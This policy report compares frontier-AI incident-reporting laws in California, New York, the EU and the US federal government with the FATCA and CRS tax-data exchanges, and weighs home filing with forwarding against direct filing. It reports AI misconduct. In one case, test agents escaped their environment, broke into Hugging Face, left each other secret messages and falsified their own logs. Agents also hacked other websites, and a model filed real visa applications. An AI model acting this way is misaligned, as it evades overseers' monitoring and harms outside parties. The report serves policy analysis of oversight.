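| Main pressure on banks | US withholding tax and national penalties | National penalties |

The hardest part of reconciling the standard with FATCA is that they cover different people. If the American teacher in Lyon opens her account in Munich, the German bank must report her under the standard because she lives in France and, once her balance is high enough, under FATCA because she is American. Her data then go to both France and the United States. A single questionnaire can ask her about both citizenship and residence, which reduces the bank's work, but the bank must still produce two files. The OECD handbook has a chapter that compares the two systems and indicates where governments could use one approach for both.

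The American absence also reduces what other countries learn. When a French resident has an account in New York, the French authority gets only the more limited data that the United States sends under FATCA. An American absence from an AI incident scheme would be more serious, because several of the leading frontier developers are American and the scheme would lack the home authority with the most to report.

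### Why a group files in each country

As under FATCA, each branch reports in the country where it is located, according to the multilateral agreement as published by the Saudi tax authority, ZATCA. The Singapore branch of a Paris bank therefore reports to the Singapore authority, which sends the French authority only the records of French residents.

Under *country-by-country reporting*, another OECD project, a multinational group with yearly revenue of at least €750 million normally files a single report on its worldwide profits, taxes and staff in the country where its parent company is resident. That country's tax authority sends the report to the tax authorities of the other countries where the group operates, under a separate multilateral agreement. If the home country has no working exchange with one of these countries, that country may require the group's local subsidiary to file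 the report there.

This is a closer model for an AI developer than either FATCA or the CRS, because the report covers the company's whole business and the home authority forwards it complete. The fallback also addresses a problem that the bank schemes do not, because a government that gets nothing from the home authority can still demand the report locally. However, the company must be ready to file in several countries whenever the exchange between governments fails.

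### Counting the filings of one group

Suppose a banking group has subsidiaries in France, Ireland and Singapore, and these three countries have active exchange relationships with every country where the subsidiaries' foreign customers live. If the subsidiaries had to report directly to each customer's government, each would file once for each of those countries.

| Subsidiary | Where its foreign customers live | Filings under the standard | Filings if it told each government directly |
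|---|---|---|---|
| France | Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, United Kingdom | 1 | 5 |
| Ireland | France, Germany, India, United Kingdom | 1 | 4 |
| Singapore | Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan, United Kingdom | 1 | 6 |
| Total | | 3 | 15 |

Each subsidiary also has some American customers. France, Ireland and Singapore all have Model 1 agreements, so the group makes three FATCA filings with the same three authorities, for a total of six filings. Under direct filing, three reports to the IRS would bring the total to 18.

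The group could pool its customers and send each foreign government one combined return. It would then make eight filings, to Australia, France, Germany, India, Ireland, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. That is only two more than it makes now, but each return could follow different rules on form, language and deadline, and the group would answer to eight authorities instead of three. Bank secrecy laws might also stop the Singapore subsidiary from sending its customers' details abroad, the problem that led to the Model 1 agreements.

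The advantage of home filing grows with the number of countries. If the French subsidiary gains its first customer from Brazil, it adds a record to a file it already has to send, while direct filing would require it to deal with a new tax authority. If each subsidiary had customers in every country to which its authority sent data in 2025, direct filing would require 87 reports from France, 90 from Ireland and 86 from Singapore. The group would make 263 filings instead of three, not counting FATCA.

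In the smaller example, the French, Irish and Singaporean authorities still send data along 15 links, but each message also carries the records of every other bank in the sending country, so one more bank adds very little work. An AI authority supervising a handful of frontier developers would send far fewer reports over its links, so maintaining them would take more work per report.

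## Whom a frontier AI developer must tell after an incident

A bank that reports under FATCA or the CRS knows in advance what it must send and when, but a frontier developer must first decide whether an event is reportable, and the answer varies between laws. By early December 2026, the European Union and California had reporting laws in force, and laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect at the start of 2027. The US federal government was also demanding reports, but Congress had passed no law requiring them.

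Reporting duties depend on where a model is developed or used, not on where its developer is based. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in the state, and California's is not limited to companies based there. The EU's rules cover models on the European market wherever their makers are based. A bank branch reports only in the country where the account is held, but a developer that offers one model in all these places may have to report in each.

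### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the reporting section on the legal site Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

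In the report, the state asks only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. A company that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to.

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, found the same definitions in both states:

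- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or modifies them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model uses deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased risk.

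Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at a single event that kills or seriously injures over fifty people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight.

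New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed its final amendments in March 2026, which brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The main difference in reporting is New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), citing the state's guidance, explains that the time runs from when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe so. New York also has the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, and a company that gives that warning must still file the 72-hour report.

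The reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new unit of the state's Department of Financial Services. The department can write further rules under the act, so details of the duty may change without new legislation. On 10 November 2026 DIGIT opened an online portal, where developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must register by 1 January. Gluck puts the penalty for not registering at $1,000 a day.

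Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the Illinois bill's requirements as similar to California's, with independent safety audits added.

The California and New York laws each offer a way to avoid a separate state report. The state may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as its own, and a developer that declares it will follow the federal standard then counts as complying with the state law. New York would still need its own copy of the report, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, but California would not. In either state, a developer that broke the federal standard would also be breaking state law. This is close to a Model 1 agreement, in which one filing meets a duty to two governments,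 but the states can use it only once a suitable federal standard exists.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The law presumes that a model has this status if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

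The article requires only that companies report "without undue delay". Specific deadlines come from the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies may sign to show that they comply with the act. A company that has signed must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

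The EU's reporting threshold is much lower than the American states'. Serious property damage can be enough, even if no one is injured and the damage is below $1 billion. The possible fines are also much larger. The Commission could fine a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue up to $300 million, while California could seek at most $1 million per violation.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Article 55 and the code | US federal demand |
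|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Statement of October 2026, with no statute behind it |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers with a model developed, deployed or operated in the state | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI companies |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate | Federal officials; process still in design |
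| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same as California | Serious incident | Incidents involving a company's models |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | "Immediately" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None stated |

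The EU has also partly solved the duplication problem among its members. A developer reports to one office that acts for all 27 countries, although national authorities can still be entitled to the report.

### The federal demand

As of September 2026, the United States had no single federal law aimed at companies that develop highly capable AI. According to a September explainer on CNA, the Singapore news channel, a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly. Older rules apply only if the incident also causes some other kind of harm. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leak. A bill before Congress would require reports of dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight.

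The White House raised its demands in October, after Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and the rest in August. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form but found the real one when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

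The response came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump set up on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It declared that companies must disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm, and called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. The statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement (Aydogan 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the statement a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

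The task force has since moved towards a procedure but not, so far, towards a binding rule:

- On 15 October it held its first official meeting and put Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, in charge of building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.
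- On 16 October three federal agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The ninth is "Notify Government", and all ten are voluntary, as NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) makes clear.
- On 17 October Clayton pointed to the visa case as a reason the task force was considering mandatory reporting, MeriTalk reported.
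- On 12 November Michael told the task force about progress on national reporting standards. Members also discussed ways for operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026)).
- On 3 December officials met companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. They set dates for outside auditors and internal controls, and the White House summary in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) mentions no reporting duty.

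If the 120 days began with the first meeting, as Stan reports, they end on 12 February 2027. Until a federal law or regulation is in place, a company that ignores the demand risks political trouble more than a fine. The Federal Trade Commission could still pursue it under existing law for deceptive practices, which may include concealing known dangers.

Under any international scheme, the home authority for American developers would have to be a government body to which they are legally required to report. At present the only such bodies in the United States are state offices. California's office may forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the statute does not mention foreign governments.

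### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test escaped their environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents had found and used a message board to communicate, and some 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

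Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found on 20 July that they were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The public therefore heard first from the victim and then from the developer. Fuller details came in late August, when OpenAI published its report alongside those of METR and Redwood Research, which it had allowed to investigate. The investigators covered only 18 days of activity and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded or what it had known earlier. No government report played a part in the disclosures or the investigation.

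OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026). A cyberattack by a model falls within the code's five-day category, so notice to the AI Office would be expected under the European rules. GovAI's summary does not give the date or contents of the notice, so it does not show whether OpenAI met the five-day limit. The notice did not automatically lead to an outside inquiry, because the EU rules do not require one.

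California reached a different result. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson later said that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

That conclusion is easy to follow for three of the four kinds of incident, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Gluck's chart includes loss of property in the loss-of-control category, which might have covered Hugging Face's costs. But Bot Mutiny lists only death or bodily injury for the matching New York provision, and the California decision fits that narrower reading.

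Whether the agents' deception was reportable is harder to judge. METR found that they left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks very much like evading a developer's monitoring. But Mission Local describes reportable incidents as happening outside an evaluation, and these agents were taking a test. METR also published its findings more than two weeks after Snow testified, so the public evidence of deception was weaker when the state first took its position. The office did not change its view afterwards. A critic could fairly argue that a test of hacking skill is not a test of deception, and that the falsified logs should have counted.

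If all three laws had covered the event and their reporting periods had started on 20 July, reports would have been due in New York on 23 July, in the EU on 25 July and in California on 4 August. But New York's law was not yet in force. Because its definitions match California's, the same break-in in 2027 would probably fall outside both states' rules.

Mission Local also mentions a Reuters report that tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. SB 53 did not cover that incident either. German officials would have had an interest in it, but a system in which developers file only with their home authority would not have informed them, because that authority had no right to a report. For such a system to work for AI, home laws would have to require reports of any incident in which foreign governments have an interest.

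### One incident in 2027, hour by hour

Suppose a listed American company with $10 billion in yearly revenue sells a model in the United States and Europe, and has signed the EU code. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March 2027, its engineers establish that an agent built on the model has escaped control. The agent has shut down part of a German electricity network, causing lasting damage, and disabled the computers at a New York hospital, where a patient has died and others are in danger. The company decides the same morning that the event is material to its investors, so all its reporting deadlines start running at the same time.

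| Latest time | Who must hear | Why |
|---|---|---|
| At once | US federal officials | The Super Intelligence Force's demand |
| Wednesday 3 March, 9 a.m. (24 hours) | Police or a public safety agency | California and New York, because lives are at risk |
| Thursday 4 March (2 days) | AI Office, and German authorities as appropriate | EU code, because of the electricity network |
| Friday 5 March, 9 a.m. (72 hours) | DIGIT | New York's RAISE Act |
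| Monday 8 March (4 business days) | Investors, through the Securities and Exchange Commission | US securities rules |
| Wednesday 17 March (15 days) | Office of Emergency Services | California's SB 53 |
| Thursday 1 April (4 weeks after the first EU report) | AI Office | EU code, if the incident is still unresolved |
| 60 days after the incident is resolved | AI Office | EU code, final report |

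The developer would probably have to report to Illinois as well, since its law resembles California's. If the agent had also copied patients' records, data breach laws could require notices in every state where those patients live. The EU's data protection regulation has its own 72-hour deadline for breaches it covers.

Some of these filings overlap. One call to an agency with jurisdiction over the hospital could probably satisfy the 24-hour rule in both states. The EU report due on Thursday would also arrive before the code's later deadlines for cyberattacks and deaths, so the company would not need a separate first report for each kind of harm.

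The reporting periods would rarely start together. If engineers had strong evidence of an incident at 3 p.m. on Monday but confirmed it only on Tuesday, New York could count from Monday and expect its report by 3 p.m. on Thursday. The securities deadline might run from a later date, when managers had worked out the cost. The company's lawyers would have to work out when the period began under each law while its engineers were trying to shut the agent down.

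### How much duplication there is now

In this worst case, the company has to notify the federal government, the emergency authorities, the AI Office and DIGIT within the first three days. By the fifteenth day, it also has to notify California, the securities regulator and probably Illinois. Six of these seven recipients are American.

Forwarding between national governments would therefore save this company only one of its seven filings, the EU's. A European developer could drop three, those to New York, California and Illinois, if its home authority forwarded its report and the American states accepted the copy. The CRS cut the banking group's 15 filings to three because seven countries were receiving reports. Too few governments receive AI incident reports so far to allow savings on that scale.

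American companies would benefit more at present from a federal standard that the states agreed to accept. They already have to file duplicate reports even when there is no accident. *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (WRFA, 2026) reports that large developers must send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, and that New York also requires quarterly summaries. That makes eight filings a year on the same subject, not counting Illinois. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

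The filings are short, at least in California, where the form has four items. Most of the effort probably goes into deciding whether and when each law applies and answering each authority's questions. Home filing would reduce that work only if foreign governments also let the home authority handle the follow-up, as the IRS does when it sends its questions about a French bank's data to the French authority.

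So far, developers have rarely had to report the same incident twice. California did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI's notice to the EU is the only official incident filing that GovAI mentions. CNA reported in November that companies often disclosed other breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. GovAI recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. If California, New York and the EU each wrote their own version of that rule, a break-in like the one in July would require three reports.

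## The case for one home filing that governments pass on

Two prominent calls for regular reporting of AI incidents used aviation, not tax, as their model. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, pointed to the way airlines and regulators study accidents and near misses (The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*). Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum that AI could adopt aviation's compulsory incident notices (DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*). The case for copying the tax systems therefore has to draw on the record of FATCA and the CRS, recent proposals for sharing information about AI incidents, and reasoning about what a home government can do that others cannot.

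### One account of the event

In the first days after a failure, the few engineers who know what happened are also the ones who have to stop it. Each report takes some of their time, because a lawyer cannot complete even California's four-item form without asking them, and every authority may then ask follow-up questions. Under home filing, one office asks the questions and shares the answers with the other authorities.

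A single report also keeps governments working from the same facts. Early accounts of an incident are often incomplete. The full story of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, came out more than a month after the first disclosure. A developer that had reported to seven authorities on different dates would have to correct each report. Under a Model 1 agreement, a bank corrects an error once, with its own tax authority, which sends the amended data on.

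### Who can make a developer answer

A foreign government's power over a developer depends on how much business the developer does in its country. The EU can credibly threaten large fines because few companies would give up the European market, but Singapore or Sierra Leone could not credibly make the same threat. Even the United States needed the 30% withholding tax to get reports from foreign banks, and few governments control payments that companies elsewhere cannot do without.

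A home authority can be given much stronger powers, such as ordering staff to testify, inspecting computers on the company's premises and prosecuting executives who lie. These powers matter more for AI incidents than for bank accounts, because the developer holds most of the evidence, including its logs and the record of what its staff knew. A regulator with these powers would not have needed to accept the limits that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in agreed to.

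Few home authorities have such powers yet. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin argue in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that an incident channel between the United States and China is of little use until each government can get the information from its own companies. In the United States, the Super Intelligence Force is not a regulator, and the main federal agency for testing AI models has a yearly budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart.

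China's government has far more power over its technology companies, but Lee and Hedlin describe oversight there as scattered among several agencies. Many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand to see a company's internal logs.

The tax systems had the same problem, and they required each country to have a domestic reporting law in order to take part. An AI agreement could likewise keep a link inactive until the home country required reporting, with penalties for failing to report.

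### What only a government can send

Secrecy laws kept banks from reporting to the IRS, and AI developers could face a similar obstacle. A full account of an attack on an electricity network might describe the network's weaknesses and the technique the model used, and a home government might restrict the export of both. California's law already requires officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they pass a report on, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Under a treaty, the home authority could remove what must stay secret and lawfully send the rest.

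So far, this obstacle is mostly hypothetical. OpenAI itself notified the EU about the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that a company can send at least a short notice across a border without a treaty.

Passing reports through governments also lets the home government say that it did not order an attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The same article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on what would happen if American agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, or the reverse. He thinks it is unclear how either government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. In a direct filing, a developer could explain that its agents had escaped, but only its government could credibly say that it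 had not ordered the attack.

### Countries with no AI law

Under direct filing, a country without a reporting law receives incident reports only if developers volunteer them. With forwarding, the home country's law requires the developer to report, and the recipient country only has to join the agreement. Wong argued for this kind of sharing across borders when he said that the lessons of a serious incident "should not be confined to one country or one company".

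Developing countries receive far more data under the CRS than they send, which is a tax precedent for such one-sided membership. An AI network would be more lopsided, because most members would have no frontier developer and so nothing to send. Many governments still seem to want the information. The leaders of the EU and 20 other countries called on 21 September 2026 for international oversight of frontier models, and 11 more have since endorsed the call, including those of Switzerland and Sierra Leone. In the same call, the leaders urged governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

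### What governments have agreed so far

Wong proposed his pilot on 28 October, at an online meeting that the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister held with 22 countries and the European Commission. Interested countries would agree on incident categories and the details to record, then work out how to collect and exchange reports securely. Taking part would be voluntary. Governments, businesses and other users of AI would submit the reports, which would include near misses that no law requires anyone to report.

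The pilot would therefore not forward developers' compulsory filings, but it could make them more useful. Tax authorities compare a bank's report with the customer's own return, and reports from users would similarly let governments check what a developer had told them. Finland and Norway said that experts from interested countries would continue the talks, but they gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

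In the Paris commitments of 9 November, made at a remote meeting called by President Macron, governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed better incident reporting. Libnanews (2026) reports that the developers also promised to disclose known risks, and that a public directory would collect non-sensitive safety evaluation results. The French announcement contained no timetable or penalties, and the commitments do not set up a way for companies to file reports or for governments to pass them on.

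At that meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Forwarding can accommodate some differences, since members of the CRS share a file format but set their own penalties. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he planned to put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. This is relevant because the G20's endorsement in 2013 helped make automatic exchange of tax data a general standard.

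The US-China channel for AI incidents carries only government messages, but it comes closest to the second half of the tax chain. President Trump and President Xi agreed in September to set it up. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described it in a speech on 10 November as a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Each side should be able to warn the other promptly about incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Under FATCA, the home authority similarly passes information to the other government, and Bessent holds that role for the American side as Treasury Secretary.

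Public statements before the November summit did not cover what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The summit, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government explained how this would work. The two sides scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, under their existing arrangements for trade talks, according to the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News (2026).

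California's law lets the state send incident reports to the federal government. It is the only one of these steps that allows a developer's own filing to move between governments. The state can also send on reports from whistleblowers at AI companies. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of incidents without company names, which could spread some lessons more widely but would come too late to help contain the incidents.

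On paper, these American steps already form a chain in which a developer reports to California, California may inform Washington, and Washington may alert Beijing. Only the developer's report is compulsory, and it may take up to 15 days. The Hugging Face break-in would not have entered the chain, because California decided that the developer did not have to report it.

### A channel built on the tax chain

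A forwarding channel for AI incidents could copy the tax systems link by link, with much shorter deadlines:

| Link | Bank reports | AI incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | End of the calendar year | The developer discovers a reportable incident, or has good reason to believe one has happened |
| Form | Common file format, with each customer's country of residence | Common file format, with California's four items, the countries affected and the countries where the model is available |
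| Home authority | Tax authority where the account is held | One body for the developer's worldwide business, in the country where it is established |
| Deadline | Nine months from the end of the year for forwarding | 24 hours for the developer's first notice, then 24 hours for forwarding |
| Legal basis | National reporting laws, a multilateral convention and links activated in pairs | The same structure, with no link until the home country has a reporting duty |
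| Effect for the reporter | A Model 1 bank that reports at home counts as compliant with FATCA | A developer that files at home counts as having reported to every linked government |
| Recipient's questions | Sent through the home authority, which may have 18 months to resolve a serious failure | Sent through the home authority, which has 24 hours to obtain an answer |

The AI Office could be the home authority for European developers such as Mistral. In the United States, Congress would have to create the reporting duty and choose the home authority. The agreement would also need a common minimum definition of a reportable incident.

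The list of affected countries on the form would help determine which governments receive what. Those countries' governments would get the whole notice, and all other members would get a short alert describing the type of failure. The developer would not have to guess which governments might be interested, and sensitive details would go to fewer places.

The home authority would also send the developer a receipt each time a foreign government confirmed delivery. The developer's duty would end when it filed at home, so it would not be held responsible if governments failed to pass the report on, but it would know from the receipts which governments had not confirmed delivery. As in country-by-country reporting, a government could demand the report from the developer's local subsidiary if the home authority did not send it or did not answer a question.

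### The 2027 incident under this channel

In the earlier example, an American company's agent damages a German electricity network and disables a New York hospital. The company establishes this at 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March 2027. Suppose a federal agency is the American home authority and has active links with the EU, Japan and Singapore.

The company files its first notice with the agency by 9 a.m. on Wednesday, naming the United States and Germany as the affected countries. By 9 a.m. on Thursday the agency has forwarded the notice to the AI Office, within the EU code's two-day limit, and the AI Office informs the German authorities. Japan and Singapore, where the company does not sell the model, receive the short alert. Their network operators can look for the same kind of intrusion, although neither country was entitled to a report from the company.

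On Thursday afternoon, German officials ask which passwords the agent used. The question goes through the AI Office to the agency, which has until Friday afternoon to get an answer. That would be slow for an emergency if it were the only route, but the company could still phone the German network operator on Tuesday, and the formal route is for companies that do not answer.

The channel removes only one of this company's seven filings, the one to the AI Office. If California, New York and Illinois all accepted the federal report in place of their own, the remaining six would fall to four rather than three, because New York would still need a copy.

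The case for forwarding is stronger if more countries pass reporting laws. Suppose that Australia, Brazil, India, Japan and the United Kingdom each require a report on the same incident, and that all five have active links with the United States:

| Arrangement | Filings under current laws | Filings if five more countries require a report |
|---|---|---|
| Direct filing | 7 | 12 |
| Home filing with forwarding | 6 | 6 |
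| Home filing with forwarding, and states accept the federal report | 4 | 4 |

Later reports would add to the difference. If the company resolves the incident on 30 April, the EU code requires updates by 1 April and 29 April and a final report by 29 June. With the initial report, the AI Office receives four documents. If the five other countries adopted the same timetable, a company filing directly would send foreign governments 24 documents. Under forwarding, it would write four, all for the home authority, provided that American law also required the updates. If it did not, foreign governments would have to request each update through the home authority or go back to asking the company directly.

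## The cases for filing with each government and for a shared portal

Under home filing with forwarding, every other government relies on the home authority to tell it about an incident. Supporters of direct filing think this is too risky when people may be in danger. Supporters of a shared portal or a single law agree that duplicate reports are a problem, but think governments can eliminate them without relying on each other to forward reports.

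### Why an authority may want its own report

An authority responsible for a power network may have only hours to act. In the 2027 example, the first notice took two days to reach the AI Office through forwarding, and answering German officials' question took another day. If the company had reported to those officials directly, they could have asked its engineers on the first call. Forwarding also gives officials in the middle a chance to shorten the account, misunderstand it or hold it back.

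The best reply is that reports can be forwarded almost immediately. If developers uploaded reports straight to a shared system, as the British FATCA arrangement allows for banks, the first notice could go out automatically after an hour unless an official at the home authority objected. Follow-up questions would still take longer than a phone call.

Direct filing also lets an authority punish a company that fails to report, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. If a developer owed its report only to an American authority, the Commission would have to complain to that authority and wait, as the IRS does under FATCA. If American officials decided an incident was not reportable, the Commission could do little unless the agreement let it demand a report from the company's European subsidiary.

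The enforcement argument is weaker for countries whose markets are too small to make large fines credible.

The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence for having several recipients. OpenAI notified the EU but did not have to tell California. If companies had to report only to California, and California forwarded the reports to other governments, no government would have received one. But a second recipient helps only if it acts on the report, and the EU rules did not require an inquiry. California could also have received a report if its definition of a reportable incident had been broader.

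### Who defends separate reports

In the United States, the argument over separate reports is part of a dispute about whether Congress should override, or "preempt", state AI laws. One of the most active defenders of the states is Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah. His bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to report safety incidents to a state AI office within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A Utah House committee approved it without dissent, but in February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the state Senate.

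The episode is a reason to worry about making a federal agency the only recipient of American reports, because the current administration opposed HB 286, a state law that required such reports. But HB 286 also contained rules on safety plans and whistleblowers, so the administration may have opposed it for reasons that had little to do with incident reports.

In June, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how AI models are built. According to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Fiefia told a Washington panel on 1 December that three years was "a lifetime in AI". But he also said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Many of the incidents that frontier AI laws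 cover would cross state lines.

Two advocacy groups make similar arguments. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called state lawmakers a "backstop" for holding technology companies accountable while Congress has stalled, according to Roll Call (2026). In late 2025 the group had argued that updating a federal law can take years, while legislatures such as California's pass hundreds of bills annually. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told the December panel that Congress should identify the strongest state protections and match them. He would leave any direct conflicts between state and federal law to the courts.

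*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, also recommends letting state laws develop and using them to inform a federal law. The states and the EU set different reporting deadlines, for example, so legislators could compare how well each works.

The EU has written its preference for direct filing into law. Article 55 of the AI Act makes no exception for a company that has already reported in its home country.

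The American arguments for filing with each government are mainly about who has the power to require reports, and they would still hold if companies wrote each report only once. A state can keep that power and accept a copy, as California and New York could if they designated a federal standard.

### The EU's single entry point

A shared portal lets a company file in one place while each authority keeps its right to a report. The European Commission proposed one in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run it. The design builds on a reporting platform that ENISA was already due to provide for makers of software and connected devices.

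Suppose criminals shut down a hospital group's computers and copy its patient records. The group may have to report the attack to a cybersecurity authority under one EU law and to a data protection authority under another. With the portal, it would enter the facts once, and the portal would send each authority the information its law requires. Each authority would still read its own report and decide what to do.

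The proposal connects the portal to five laws, which cover cybersecurity in important sectors, personal data, the digital resilience of financial firms, electronic identity services, and the resilience of critical infrastructure. The AI Act is not among them, so a frontier developer would still report to the AI Office separately. Legislators could connect other laws later.

A portal does not give those laws a common definition or deadline. In the same package, the Commission proposed extending one deadline, for reporting data breaches, from 72 to 96 hours. It would also require reports only for breaches likely to create a high risk for the people affected. The other laws would keep their own tests for what counts as an incident, so the company's lawyers would still have to apply each test.

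The portal needs the approval of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Commission's proposal gives ENISA 18 months after the law enters into force to get the portal ready. Even if the EU adopted the law at the end of 2026, companies would probably have to file separately until the middle of 2028.

Connecting the AI Act to the portal would save developers little work in most cases, because they already report to one EU office. It would help when an incident also involved stolen personal data, since the company could send both reports together. But the portal would gather reports of unfixed vulnerabilities in one place, making it a target for attackers, and an outage could delay every report at once.

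### How a portal differs from forwarding

Both arrangements let the company submit once, but they give the home authority very different roles:

| | Home filing with forwarding | Shared portal |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the report | The home authority holds the original and sends copies to its partners | Each authority holds its own copy, and the operator mainly passes reports on |
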